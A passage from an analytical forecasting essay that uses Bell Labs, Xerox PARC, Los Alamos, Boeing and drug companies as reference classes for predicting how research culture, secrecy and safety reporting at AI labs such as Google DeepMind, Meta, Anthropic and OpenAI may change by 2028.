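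Publication counts can also lag behind a change in how a company controls research. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and a half of their performance points through patents, but its output of scientific papers kept rising for another three years.

### Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, belonged to AT&T when AT&T had a near monopoly on American telephone service. AT&T's local telephone companies helped pay for the research. *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, an article from around the time of AT&T's breakup, reports that the lab employed more than 25,000 people in 1982, about 3,300 of them with PhDs. Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks* reports that only 300 to 400 people worked in physical sciences research in the late 1970s. The famous research culture therefore belonged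 to a small part of a large engineering organization.

In 1984 the US government broke up AT&T. The local phone companies became independent, and their research payments went to a new lab, Bellcore, which they owned jointly. That left AT&T's equipment maker, Western Electric, to support Bell Labs, where research gradually became more product-oriented, according to *Bell Labs*, an encyclopedia entry. From the early 1990s, about half the researchers worked with business units on joint projects that had milestones and timetables, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*. AT&T split again in 1996, and three-quarters of the lab's staff went to the new equipment company, Lucent, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Bell Telephone Laboratories*. By the early 2000s Lucent was shrinking, and the lab had about 600 researchers, half as many as in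 1999. Only about 60 of them did basic research in the physical sciences.

Former employees disagree about when the culture changed. A former researcher named Tyson told Physics Today for *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* that the lab had been going downhill continuously since 1984. But Norman Wilson joined that year, and in a mailing-list post, *AT&T Research* (Wilson, 2020), he recalls good morale and managers who let researchers in his department work on whatever interested them. Dick Slusher spent 41 years at the lab and left in the 2000s. For the first 30 of those years, he told Physics Today for *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, the criterion was "Do good physics". Later he was expected to help the company, and finally to find work that outsiders would fund. (The lab's vice president of research replied that about 20% of its 850 staff still did undirected research.)

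If Wilson and Slusher are right, parts of the old culture lasted years longer than the money that had supported it. Someone who predicted in 1984 that Bell Labs would become more commercial was correct, but might have been wrong to say it would happen by the end of 1986. A forecast that ends in 2028 could get the timing wrong in the same way.

Bellcore may be the better example of the problem with rivals. Its seven owners began to compete with each other, and Hoke reports in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* that this made them less willing to use a shared lab. They decided to sell it.

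Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, PARC, in 1970. Researchers there built the first computer with a graphical user interface, which used windows and icons, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from such interfaces. Arora and colleagues point out in their 2020 draft that Xerox did very well out of the laser printer, which was close to its main business of copying, and that such inventions repaid its investment in PARC, at least for a time. Even so, people often say that Xerox wasted PARC's research. Xerox kept the lab until 2023, then donated it to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute.

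Bell Labs was threatened when its parent lost its protected income, while PARC struggled because its researchers invented things its parent was badly placed to sell. Either problem could plausibly lead a lab to lose its freedom. But two labs remembered for their inventions aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, and a history of either one can't separate the effect of ownership from that of recessions, managers or changes in technology.

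### Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger

For most of the decade after it acquired DeepMind, Google let the lab pursue long-term research such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the combined lab became responsible for the Gemini models. Fortune (2026) links the merger to Google's return to a "shipping culture", which prioritizes releasing products.

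In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The rules included tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. But Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left for Anthropic, gave a similar account under his own name. He writes in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, to the point that he couldn't do the work he thought most important.

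These limits differ from the earlier decline in publishing at large companies. Basic science papers fell most in that decline, which suggested that the companies were doing less basic science. DeepMind's embargo covers the papers most useful to competitors, as one would expect from a lab that still values its research and wants to keep it from rivals.

DeepMind has also become less successful at keeping researchers. Zeki Data, a company that uses public information to track research and engineering staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic. The main AlphaFold paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects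 over the previous year, including work related to Gemini.

Zeki's researchers suggest that the publishing rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. That is possible, but Anthropic and OpenAI are also secretive about how they train their best models, so researchers who wanted openness would have had little reason to go there. Rivals were offering very high pay and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Staff descriptions of the job are the clearest evidence of a cultural change. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

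In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive and became its chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it from California and reports to Google's chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers say the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputes this and says the lab will keep separate leadership and research autonomy. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people who say Hassabis was not forced out.

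A founder's departure is a reason to raise the probability that a lab has dropped its blueprint, since the Stanford startups with a different leader were much more likely to have changed two or more parts of their blueprint. The increase should be smaller here because Hassabis remains chairman and his successor comes from inside the lab.

The larger uncertainty is whether the answer for DeepMind is already yes. The question compares 2028 with the lab's first two years, when it was a small London startup not yet owned by Google. Since then, control has probably shifted from the judgement of fellow scientists towards formal approval and product deadlines. A second change, in why people stay or how the lab selects them, is harder to establish. If coders decide that people still stay mainly for challenging work and that the lab selects them much as it did in 2010, the answer is no. A forecaster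 should still give DeepMind a clearly higher probability than Anthropic.

### Meta's reorganizations

Meta founded its research lab, FAIR, in 2013, and FAIR became known for publishing its work openly. In 2025 Meta put FAIR into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, together with the teams that build its models and AI products. That October it cut about 600 jobs in the division. Yann LeCun, FAIR's first director, left soon afterwards to start a company.

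Meta made further changes in 2026, laying off 8,000 people across the company and moving 7,000 others to AI teams, according to Chandler (2026) in *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams*. If that figure is right, Meta moved more people into AI work in one restructuring than Anthropic employed in September. Meta had originally hired many of them for other jobs, so a parent company can change who works on AI without changing how its lab recruits. In June, Meta's new head of AI research, Dawn Song, described the next frontier as agents that are "economically valuable", as Hale (2026) reports in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*. One phrase from a new executive is weak evidence, but it describes a very different aim from the open-ended science that FAIR was known for.

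For Meta, the answer to the blueprint question depends heavily on what counts as the lab. If it is FAIR, the starting point is a research group from 2013, and a yes is likely. If it is the division Meta created in 2025, its first two years don't end until 2027, which leaves little time for it to abandon the blueprint it started with. Whoever writes the question has to specify which one it covers before anyone forecasts it.

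### Where the comparison fits

Corporate labs are a close match for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division. Both depend on profits from their parent companies' other businesses, and the parents can reorganize them at will. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well overall even without the best model because it has its own chips, cloud business and products, but that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic.

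Unlike Bell Labs, which shrank, DeepMind has grown its research and engineering staff by about 27% a year since 2022, by Zeki's estimate. Its researchers risk losing their freedom because Google wants them to work on Gemini, and a forecaster who watches only for layoffs and budget cuts could miss this.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, and they sell the results of their research almost directly. In Arora and colleagues' model, a company that uses its own research heavily has good reason to keep paying for it. The labs also can't easily buy what they need elsewhere, because few universities can afford to train a leading model. Arora and Belenzon found that in the 1920s and 1930s, companies in fields where American universities lagged were the most inclined to invest in science, and they note that corporate research still flourishes in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore mostly lack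 the usual reason for cutting a research lab.

It does exist for some researchers there. Work that doesn't improve the next model, such as some long-term science, is in much the same position as physics at Bell Labs. OpenAI's goal of time-discounted revenue puts this work under further pressure, because results ten years away count for little.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a stronger reason for secrecy than AT&T or Xerox had. A rival that learns how to train a better model can use the method within months, and neither company has another large business to fall back on. But secrecy has limits, because researchers who change employers take much of their knowledge with them, and a lab that forbids publishing may find it harder to recruit people who care about their scientific reputation. On balance, a forecaster should expect both companies to publish less of their most valuable research by 2028,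 even without government pressure.

That would not settle the question about blueprints, because stricter review of papers could change how a lab controls its work without changing why employees join or how they are selected. The history of corporate labs is a reason to raise the probability for Anthropic and OpenAI only slightly above the rate for startups.

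## National laboratories and defense contractors

The companies that owned Bell Labs and PARC could decide for themselves how much research to publish. At a nuclear weapons laboratory or a defense contractor, the government makes much of that decision, since it is the main customer and classifies the most sensitive work. Defense contractors also answer to shareholders, while the government owns the weapons laboratories and pays their costs.

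### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico developed the first atomic bombs and still designs nuclear weapons. The government owns the site, but an outside contractor employs the staff and runs the laboratory under a management and operating contract. The customer, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and grades its performance every year.

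*Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the terms of the current contract. The first five years are worth about $11.4 billion, including up to $130 million in fees that depend on the annual grades. Those fees are about 1% of the total, so the contractor's main incentive is probably to keep the contract. NNSA can extend it by up to five years, worth roughly another $11.7 billion, or let it expire and hire someone else.

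The Energy Department is the main safety regulator of its own sites, which is unusual among nuclear operators (GAO, *Department of Energy*, 2016). It wants weapons work finished on schedule but also enforces the rules that can delay it. AI companies that test their own models before release have a similar conflict.

### The 2004 stoppage at Los Alamos

On 16 July 2004 the laboratory's director suspended all work except activities designated as critical. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes two incidents from the preceding weeks. A laser had partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection, and staff had reported two classified computer disks missing. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened. (Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.)

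Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. Almost all of the 341 low-risk ones, such as administration and unclassified computer work, resumed by the middle of August. Before they could resume, supervisors had to meet each employee individually to confirm that he or she was committed to the rules. Most of the 18 riskiest activities resumed between October and the following February. Staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns and had to fix 430 of them before restarting.

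GAO attributed the problems partly to employees' long-standing view that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. NNSA's local manager, who had arrived three months before the stoppage, thought the safety culture was less rigorous than at other Energy Department sites.

Nobody knows what the stoppage cost, because the laboratory didn't record the hours people spent on it. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and NNSA put the maximum at $370 million. The contractor, the University of California, paid little of this because NNSA agreed to reimburse almost all of it, although NNSA was still contesting $14.3 million in late 2005.

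An AI company would have to pay for a stoppage itself. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so if a stoppage halted its sales, it would lose more than $121 million within two days. Stoppages are fairly common at national laboratories. Los Alamos had already suspended some plutonium work in 2003, and two laboratories in California stopped work after safety problems in the months after July 2004. Given the cost, a forecaster shouldn't expect AI labs to stop work as readily, especially since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

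### Two changes of contractor

The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943. In 2003, before the stoppage, the Energy Department decided to open the university's exclusive contract to competition, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). The department did so because the university had not fixed a pattern of management problems. In June 2006 the contract passed to Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of the university and three companies, including the engineering firm Bechtel.

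The first results were mixed. In October 2006 police searched a subcontractor's home and found classified documents and a USB drive that the subcontractor had taken from the laboratory. The consortium had promised that all but one of the 19 nuclear facilities would have compliant safety documents by the end of 2007, but in November only two did. Laboratory officials pointed out that security incidents had declined since fiscal year 2006. GAO replied that the period was too short to show a trend.

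Forecasters will have a similar problem with Google DeepMind, which changed leaders in August 2026. By the end of 2028, they will have little more than two years of evidence about what the change did.

The consortium's longer record was poor. The laboratory's main plutonium facility suspended operations from 2013 to 2017 after a series of violations, including one in which workers placed plutonium rods dangerously close together. In 2014 a waste container that Los Alamos staff had packed with the wrong absorbent exploded in an underground repository, which then closed for three years. NNSA let the contract expire in 2018, although it could have run until 2026, and hired Triad National Security. Triad's members are the research organization Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and, once again, the University of California.

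In 2022 GAO reported improvements under Triad. Managers had started reporting incidents in which they were the main people involved. The old policy had required so many extra steps for safety issues rated medium or high risk that staff rarely used those ratings, and Triad removed some of the steps. But some groups still reported every issue, while others waited until an issue crossed a set threshold. NNSA officials also worried that some limits on handling plutonium had become so strict that frustrated staff might get around them.

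The Santa Fe New Mexican (2022), describing the same report, said the laboratory's culture often put productivity ahead of safety. Los Alamos was under pressure to expand at the time. The law required it to produce at least 30 plutonium cores for warheads in 2026, although for over two decades the country had not been able to make more than ten a year. The laboratory's budget request rose from about $2 billion for 2018 to $4.6 billion for 2023.

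The latest official review is the Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026). Inspectors examined two safety systems at the plutonium facility in mid-2025 and found that Triad, the laboratory's contractor, generally ran them according to the rules. They also made four formal findings against Triad, including that it did not investigate significant problems well enough to identify their causes. Reviewers had made a closely related criticism under the previous contractor, that the laboratory rarely checked whether its corrections worked.

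Los Alamos is evidence that replacing the organization in charge may not change how people work. By contrast, most of the Stanford startups that had hired an outside chief executive had changed their employment blueprint. The two results may be compatible, because the startups were small and the researchers measured something different. Each change at Los Alamos was also only partial, since the university was part of all three contractors and some of the people who spoke to GAO for Triad had worked at the lab under its predecessor.

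Congress asked for many of these reviews because of scandals at Los Alamos, so the laboratory may be unusually troubled, but similar problems occurred elsewhere. According to Claims Journal's *GAO* (2007), the three weapons laboratories had nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses between 2000 and 2007, and auditors partly blamed a lax attitude to safety procedures.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Los Alamos recorded 81 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in fiscal year 2002 and 98 in the year before the stoppage. The increase could mean that more went wrong or that people reported a larger share of incidents. If an AI lab discloses more incidents in 2028 than in 2026, a forecaster will face the same ambiguity.

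### Whether employees felt free to object

In 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, reported a "failed safety culture" at a nuclear waste plant under construction in Washington state. A manager there said he had lost his position for raising safety concerns. The Energy Department agreed to find out whether other sites had the same problem and hired outside specialists to survey employees at those sites.

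The specialists began with a project to build a plutonium research facility at Los Alamos, estimated to cost more than $4 billion. In January 2012 they invited about 843 people to take a survey, and 707 (84%) did. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Assessment of Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) gives the results. The table shows the approximate share of each group that agreed with three statements.

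| Group | Management does not tolerate retaliation | I can openly challenge management's decisions | Constructive criticism is encouraged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal project office | 80% | 95% | 62% |
| Los Alamos staff | 75% | 60% | 68% |
| Sargent & Lundy, a subcontractor | 78% | 68% | 80% |
| Merrick & Company, a subcontractor | 65% | 48% | 70% |
| Others | 65% | 68% | 70% |

The federal officials who oversaw the project felt much freer to challenge decisions than the people designing and building it. An AI lab's senior staff could be just as wrong about how safe their juniors feel challenging decisions. But the officials were also the least likely to say that constructive criticism was encouraged, so a forecaster shouldn't judge openness by responses to a single statement.

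Interviews gave a more favorable picture than the survey. Most interviewees from the contractors said that nothing really stopped people from raising safety concerns. Every Merrick interviewee who rated how well the project encouraged people to identify and solve problems rated it highly, but fewer than half of Merrick's survey respondents felt able to challenge management openly. These were different questions, and different people may have answered them. Even so, coders for the blueprint question may get too favorable a picture, because they will rely heavily on interviews.

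Outside specialists surveyed staff at four more sites, and GAO compared the results. Between 60% and 78% of contractor employees agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation, depending on the site and the contractor. These figures are the closest thing to a base rate for how safe employees in dangerous work feel about raising concerns. A forecaster should first check who ran the survey if an AI lab reports 95% agreement with the same statement.

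The department's sites and contractors gave reason for suspicion when they surveyed themselves. GAO found that many of these surveys overstated how open the workplace was, and response rates were as low as about 5%. At one site in South Carolina, replies dropped off within hours after an employee asked whether the folder holding the completed surveys was anonymous, and only 18 of 97 people answered. At the Hanford site in Washington, officials abandoned a survey after discovering they could link answers to names. When they tried again, an employee who had helped design the survey heard that some managers were pressing staff to answer favorably.

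Employees also had little reason to expect the government to protect them. In the 20 years before GAO's 2016 report, the department issued only two violation notices to contractors for unlawful retaliation. It has since clarified its power to fine contractors, and its inspectors have been reviewing how sites run their surveys. According to GAO, the inspectors were still finding significant weaknesses more than a decade after the first survey.

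### Defense contractors and the case of Boeing

US military spending fell after the Cold War, and in 1993 Pentagon officials told defense executives to expect fewer companies. A wave of mergers followed. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. According to the Defense Department, the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, which sell directly to the government, fell from 51 in the 1990s to five.

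These mergers could in principle form a reference class of events, as stock market listings do, but contractors seldom publish employee surveys, and Glassdoor didn't exist at the time. Most claims about how the mergers affected culture rest on accounts of single companies, most famously Boeing.

According to the usual account, engineers ran Boeing until 1997, when executives from McDonnell Douglas arrived and began to prioritize costs and the share price. Harry Stonecipher, who had led McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. He told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. In 2001, the company moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it built airliners, to Chicago.

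Stonecipher's remark is good evidence of what he intended, but not of what caused Boeing's later failures. The best known are the crashes of two 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing launched the 737 Max in 2011, 14 years after the merger, under a chief executive who had come from neither of the merged companies. Boeing was under intense pressure from Airbus, which was already selling a more fuel-efficient competitor. Layoffs and outsourcing had also changed the company since the merger. Any of these could have contributed, and people still dispute how much the merger did.

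The aircraft that crashed were civil designs sold to airlines, so we can learn little from the crashes about how secret work for a military customer affects a company. They are more relevant to what happens when a company helps certify its own products.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do some of its certification work. Boeing pays these employees, but they act for the FAA, so they may have to reject something their employer wants to sell. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of this arrangement, according to Fox Business' *Boeing management, employees had 'disconnect' on safety, panel finds*. The FAA appointed the panel, which started work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024.

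The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and employees were confused about their role in them. Some interviewees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

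Boeing had already reorganized the unit that does the FAA's work, and the experts thought this had reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. An AI lab's internal safety team with the power to delay a release would have the same weakness if product managers could influence its members' pay.

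The review panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with all 53, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel suggested that Boeing take six months to produce a plan, but the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days. A statement from Senator Cantwell's office (2024) at a hearing that April said interference was still occurring.

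The report can't settle the argument about the merger. The panel examined Boeing's safety management only from 2009 onwards, so it couldn't compare the later culture with an earlier one. The report also covered only the commercial airplane business, so anyone who cites it as evidence about defense contracting is applying a finding from one part of Boeing to another.

### What shareholders add

Los Alamos and Boeing had similar trouble getting employees to report problems, although only Boeing has shareholders. Los Alamos also had trouble with schedules taking priority over safety, even though the government reimbursed its costs. Managers can cut corners under pressure from investors or from a government that wants warheads by a certain year. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that OpenAI's nonprofit control, or the limited voting power of Anthropic's public shareholders, will keep deadlines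 from affecting safety work.

Ownership more clearly affects what the government can do about a problem. NNSA twice replaced the organization running Los Alamos, and the laboratory stayed open under the same owner. The Pentagon can't replace Boeing's management. It can cancel a contract or withhold payment, but so few prime contractors are left that it may have nobody else to buy from. For most purposes, an AI company is closer to Boeing, because a government that disliked how the company was run would have to regulate it, buy from a rival or threaten its business.

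### Government pressure on AI labs in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened part of the company's business. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

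The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

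The dispute showed that the government could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, but Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue comes from private customers. Its stock market listing went ahead less than two months after it lost the appeal. A company that ran Los Alamos would have lost its only customer there, and a contractor that depends on military sales might not have survived. This is a strong reason not to use either national laboratories or defense contractors as the main reference class for Anthropic's culture.

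Refusing may even have helped to preserve that culture, because employees who had joined for the safety mission might have objected more to unrestricted military use than to losing a customer. The company could still give way later if the designation starts to deter private customers that work with the Pentagon. A forecaster should watch for new terms between the company and the Pentagon, and for resignations that follow.

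The comparison with government work fits better on secrecy. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that nobody had yet deployed, which its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about other cryptographic weaknesses. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg relayed this from The New York Times in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

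In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Weapons laboratories routinely restrict findings to the people who need them, and the companies did the same here. But the companies still decided for themselves whether to continue, which the staff of a weapons laboratory generally can't do when the government tells them to stop.

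Keeping a security weakness secret differs from the commercial limits on publishing at Google DeepMind, which protect a lead over rivals. A company can lift a commercial embargo once the method is out of date, but it may have to keep a weakness secret until everyone who relies on the vulnerable system has replaced it. That could take years, and the government may want a say in deciding when the replacement is complete.

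SpaceX is the lab owner that most resembles a defense contractor. It launches military satellites and has shareholders. If the staff of the AI business it acquired adopt the rocket company's habits, the post-Cold War defense mergers will be a better comparison than Silicon Valley startups, but there is less systematic evidence about culture for those mergers than for the other cases.

### What each group can help to predict

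National laboratories are most useful for predicting how an AI lab would handle secrets if governments came to treat more of its research as dangerous. Their history suggests that restrictions would begin with particular projects, that managers would then have to decide who could see what, and that stricter rules wouldn't guarantee better compliance. Los Alamos destroyed or consolidated tens of thousands of classified disks and other removable storage media around the time of its 2004 work stoppage, but a subcontractor still took secrets home two years later.

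Both groups are useful for predicting whether employees at AI labs will report problems. At the Energy Department's sites and at Boeing, a substantial share of staff doubted that they could object safely, even where written rules protected them. A forecaster should expect some of the same doubt at AI labs, including those with good written policies. The evidence is weaker on whether this doubt grows or shrinks over two years, because most published surveys give results for a single date.

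National laboratories and defense contractors aren't much help in predicting pay, turnover or the effects of very fast growth. Los Alamos has recently grown quickly for a laboratory of its age, but it is in a remote town and has trouble attracting staff, whereas AI researchers can usually change employers without moving. Defense contractors compete for some of the same engineers, but they don't usually offer early employees shares that could make them rich.

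Government secrecy would probably also matter less to the question about founders' employment blueprints than one might expect. Security clearances and restricted projects would make control more formal, but they would not necessarily change selection, because the lab could still choose as before among the applicants who can get a clearance.

These groups are therefore most useful for adjusting a forecast to account for possible government control. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a yes at 15% without heavy government control and 35% with it, and sees a one in ten chance that such control arrives early enough to matter. The combined probability is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 35%, or 17%. All three numbers are invented, but even a large effect adds little to the forecast, here two percentage points, when its cause is unlikely. If the National Security Agency's request turns into a legal order,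 or Congress gives the government similar powers over other research, the forecaster should first raise the estimated chance of heavy government control.

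## Pharmaceutical firms and product approval

A government can control what a company sells without being its customer. In the United States, a pharmaceutical firm can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Of the five comparison groups, only drug firms need this kind of approval for nearly every new product, and they have organized much of their work around getting it.

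A firm first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. Trials usually have three phases. The firm gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to check its safety, then to as many as several hundred patients to find a dose and see whether it seems to work, and finally to hundreds or thousands of patients to compare it with a placebo or another treatment. The firm then sends the FDA the results, a description of how it will make the drug, and a draft label. FDA staff analyze the data themselves, which takes about ten months for an ordinary application. Inspectors may also visit the trial sites and the factory. After approval, the firm must keep reporting side effects, and inspectors keep visiting the factory.

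This process creates jobs that most software companies don't have. Statisticians write the analysis plan before anyone sees the results, monitors check the data against hospital records, and regulatory specialists prepare the application. US manufacturing rules also require every drug maker to have a quality control unit with the authority to reject ingredients and finished drugs, and managers can't lawfully ship a batch the unit has rejected. At an AI lab, executives usually decide how much authority a safety team has.

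Approval also affects which firms do well. In 1962 Congress began to require evidence that a new drug works; before that, it had required only evidence of safety. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had since fallen by more than half, though economists still dispute the cause. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that research at small American firms became much less productive, while large firms gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Today's large drug firms are therefore partly the ones that coped best with regulation, and an AI company might cope less well.

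### Scientists at regulated firms

*Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2004) describes several drug companies that relied on trial protocols and batch records but did not manage their scientists in the same way. The paper covers nine American and European firms from 1975 to 1990. Together, these firms did about a quarter of the world's privately funded drug research.

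Until the late 1970s, firms mostly looked for drugs by giving large numbers of compounds to animals and observing the effects. One test for anxiety drugs timed how long rats struggled in buckets of water. Good researchers learned a great deal from such work, but managers couldn't easily measure what they had learned, so firms paid researchers mainly fixed salaries. In 1978 Squibb announced captopril, a blood pressure drug its researchers had found with a laboratory test of one specific biological mechanism. As other firms adopted this approach, their scientists needed to know more biochemistry and genetics. Outside scientists could judge their skill in these fields, so firms could now promote researchers partly for what they published.

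The economists used more than a hundred interviews to score each firm in each year from 1 to 5 on how much a scientist's outside reputation counted towards promotion. Firms with low scores restricted publishing, while firms with high scores promoted people much as a university biology department would, using publication records and letters from leading academics.

The economists wanted to know whether firms that rewarded publishing neglected practical results. They looked at how a research team's budget changed after the team filed a larger number of important patents than expected. Teams typically had four to seven PhDs and spent an average of $1.58 million a year, in 1986 dollars. At firms where publishing mattered little, teams with good patent results gained about $180,000 relative to teams with poor ones. At firms where it mattered a lot, the difference was more than $350,000. The relationship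 was stronger when the economists controlled for permanent differences between research programs and for trends over time.

The study covers only nine firms, so its evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. But it is a good reason not to assume that an AI lab must give up its scientific culture when it starts to reward useful products. Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing are better evidence of such a change than its product deadlines are. *Balancing Incentives* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 1999), an earlier version of the study, also reports that the budget rewards were weaker at firms that made research spending decisions more centrally.

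The data also allow a rough estimate of how quickly firms change. The economists recorded five moves to policies giving more weight to publishing, and none in the other direction. Nine firms over 16 years make at most 144 firm-years, so the rate was about 3.5% a year, or 7% over two years. This change is too narrow to settle the question about employment blueprints. It was also slow for a practice that seems to have worked. In the abstract of *Untangling the Origins of Competitive Advantage*, the same economists say that science-driven drug discovery improved performance but spread slowly, and that the firms in the worst starting positions adopted it most aggressively.

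All these results concern the search for new drugs, before human trials begin. Cockburn and colleagues note that quite different people nearly always do the later testing. If governments required approval for AI models, the work of people who test and document models might similarly change much more than the work of people who invent training methods. The two jobs overlap more at an AI lab, though, because researchers test a model throughout its development.

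### Genentech after Roche bought it

Genentech, founded near San Francisco in 1976, was one of the first biotechnology companies and had a reputation for letting its scientists publish and follow their own ideas. The Swiss drug company Roche bought a majority stake in 1990 but left Genentech largely independent. In March 2009 Roche agreed to pay about $47 billion for the remaining shares, after Genentech's directors had resisted for months.

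Many people expected Genentech's scientists to leave. Roche responded by keeping Genentech's research and early development as a separate unit with its own head, while merging other operations, such as manufacturing, into its own. Genentech remained on Fortune's list of the best American employers for years afterwards. In 2024, however, Genentech merged its cancer immunology department into another one, and the well-known head of cancer immunology left.

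Roche had unusually good reasons to be careful with Genentech. It had already owned most of the company for 19 years, and Genentech's cancer drugs were among Roche's most profitable products. Acquisitions often go worse for the scientists involved. Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006) found that inventors at acquired drug companies tended to produce fewer patents when the buyer integrated their company, and that the drop was largest among those who lost standing in the process.

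Google likewise left DeepMind largely free for nine years before the 2023 merger. In both cases, the purchase date would have been a poor guide to when the research culture changed. The parent's decision to combine research groups is a better guide for forecasters.

### What Merck reported about Vioxx

Approval requires a firm to show its evidence to officials, but doesn't guarantee that the firm will be as open with anyone else. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In a trial called VIGOR, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. The researchers suggested that naproxen might protect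 the heart, in which case Vioxx wasn't necessarily doing harm.

In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern. The article had omitted three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx, so the true comparison was 20 to 4 instead of 17 to 4. At least two authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication.

Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date chosen in advance, and that it had told the FDA about them in 2000. The academic authors also stood by the article. The editors answered that the cut-off for heart problems was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, and that nobody had told them this. Counting harms for a shorter period than benefits tends to make a drug look better than it is.

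Merck's reply is a reasonable defense against the charge of hiding the heart attacks from the FDA. But doctors who read only the article saw a lower figure than the FDA had. The FDA also could not order a label change, a power Congress gave it only in 2007, and the Vioxx label did not include the VIGOR heart findings until April 2002. In September 2001, before the label changed, the FDA warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the risk to the heart.

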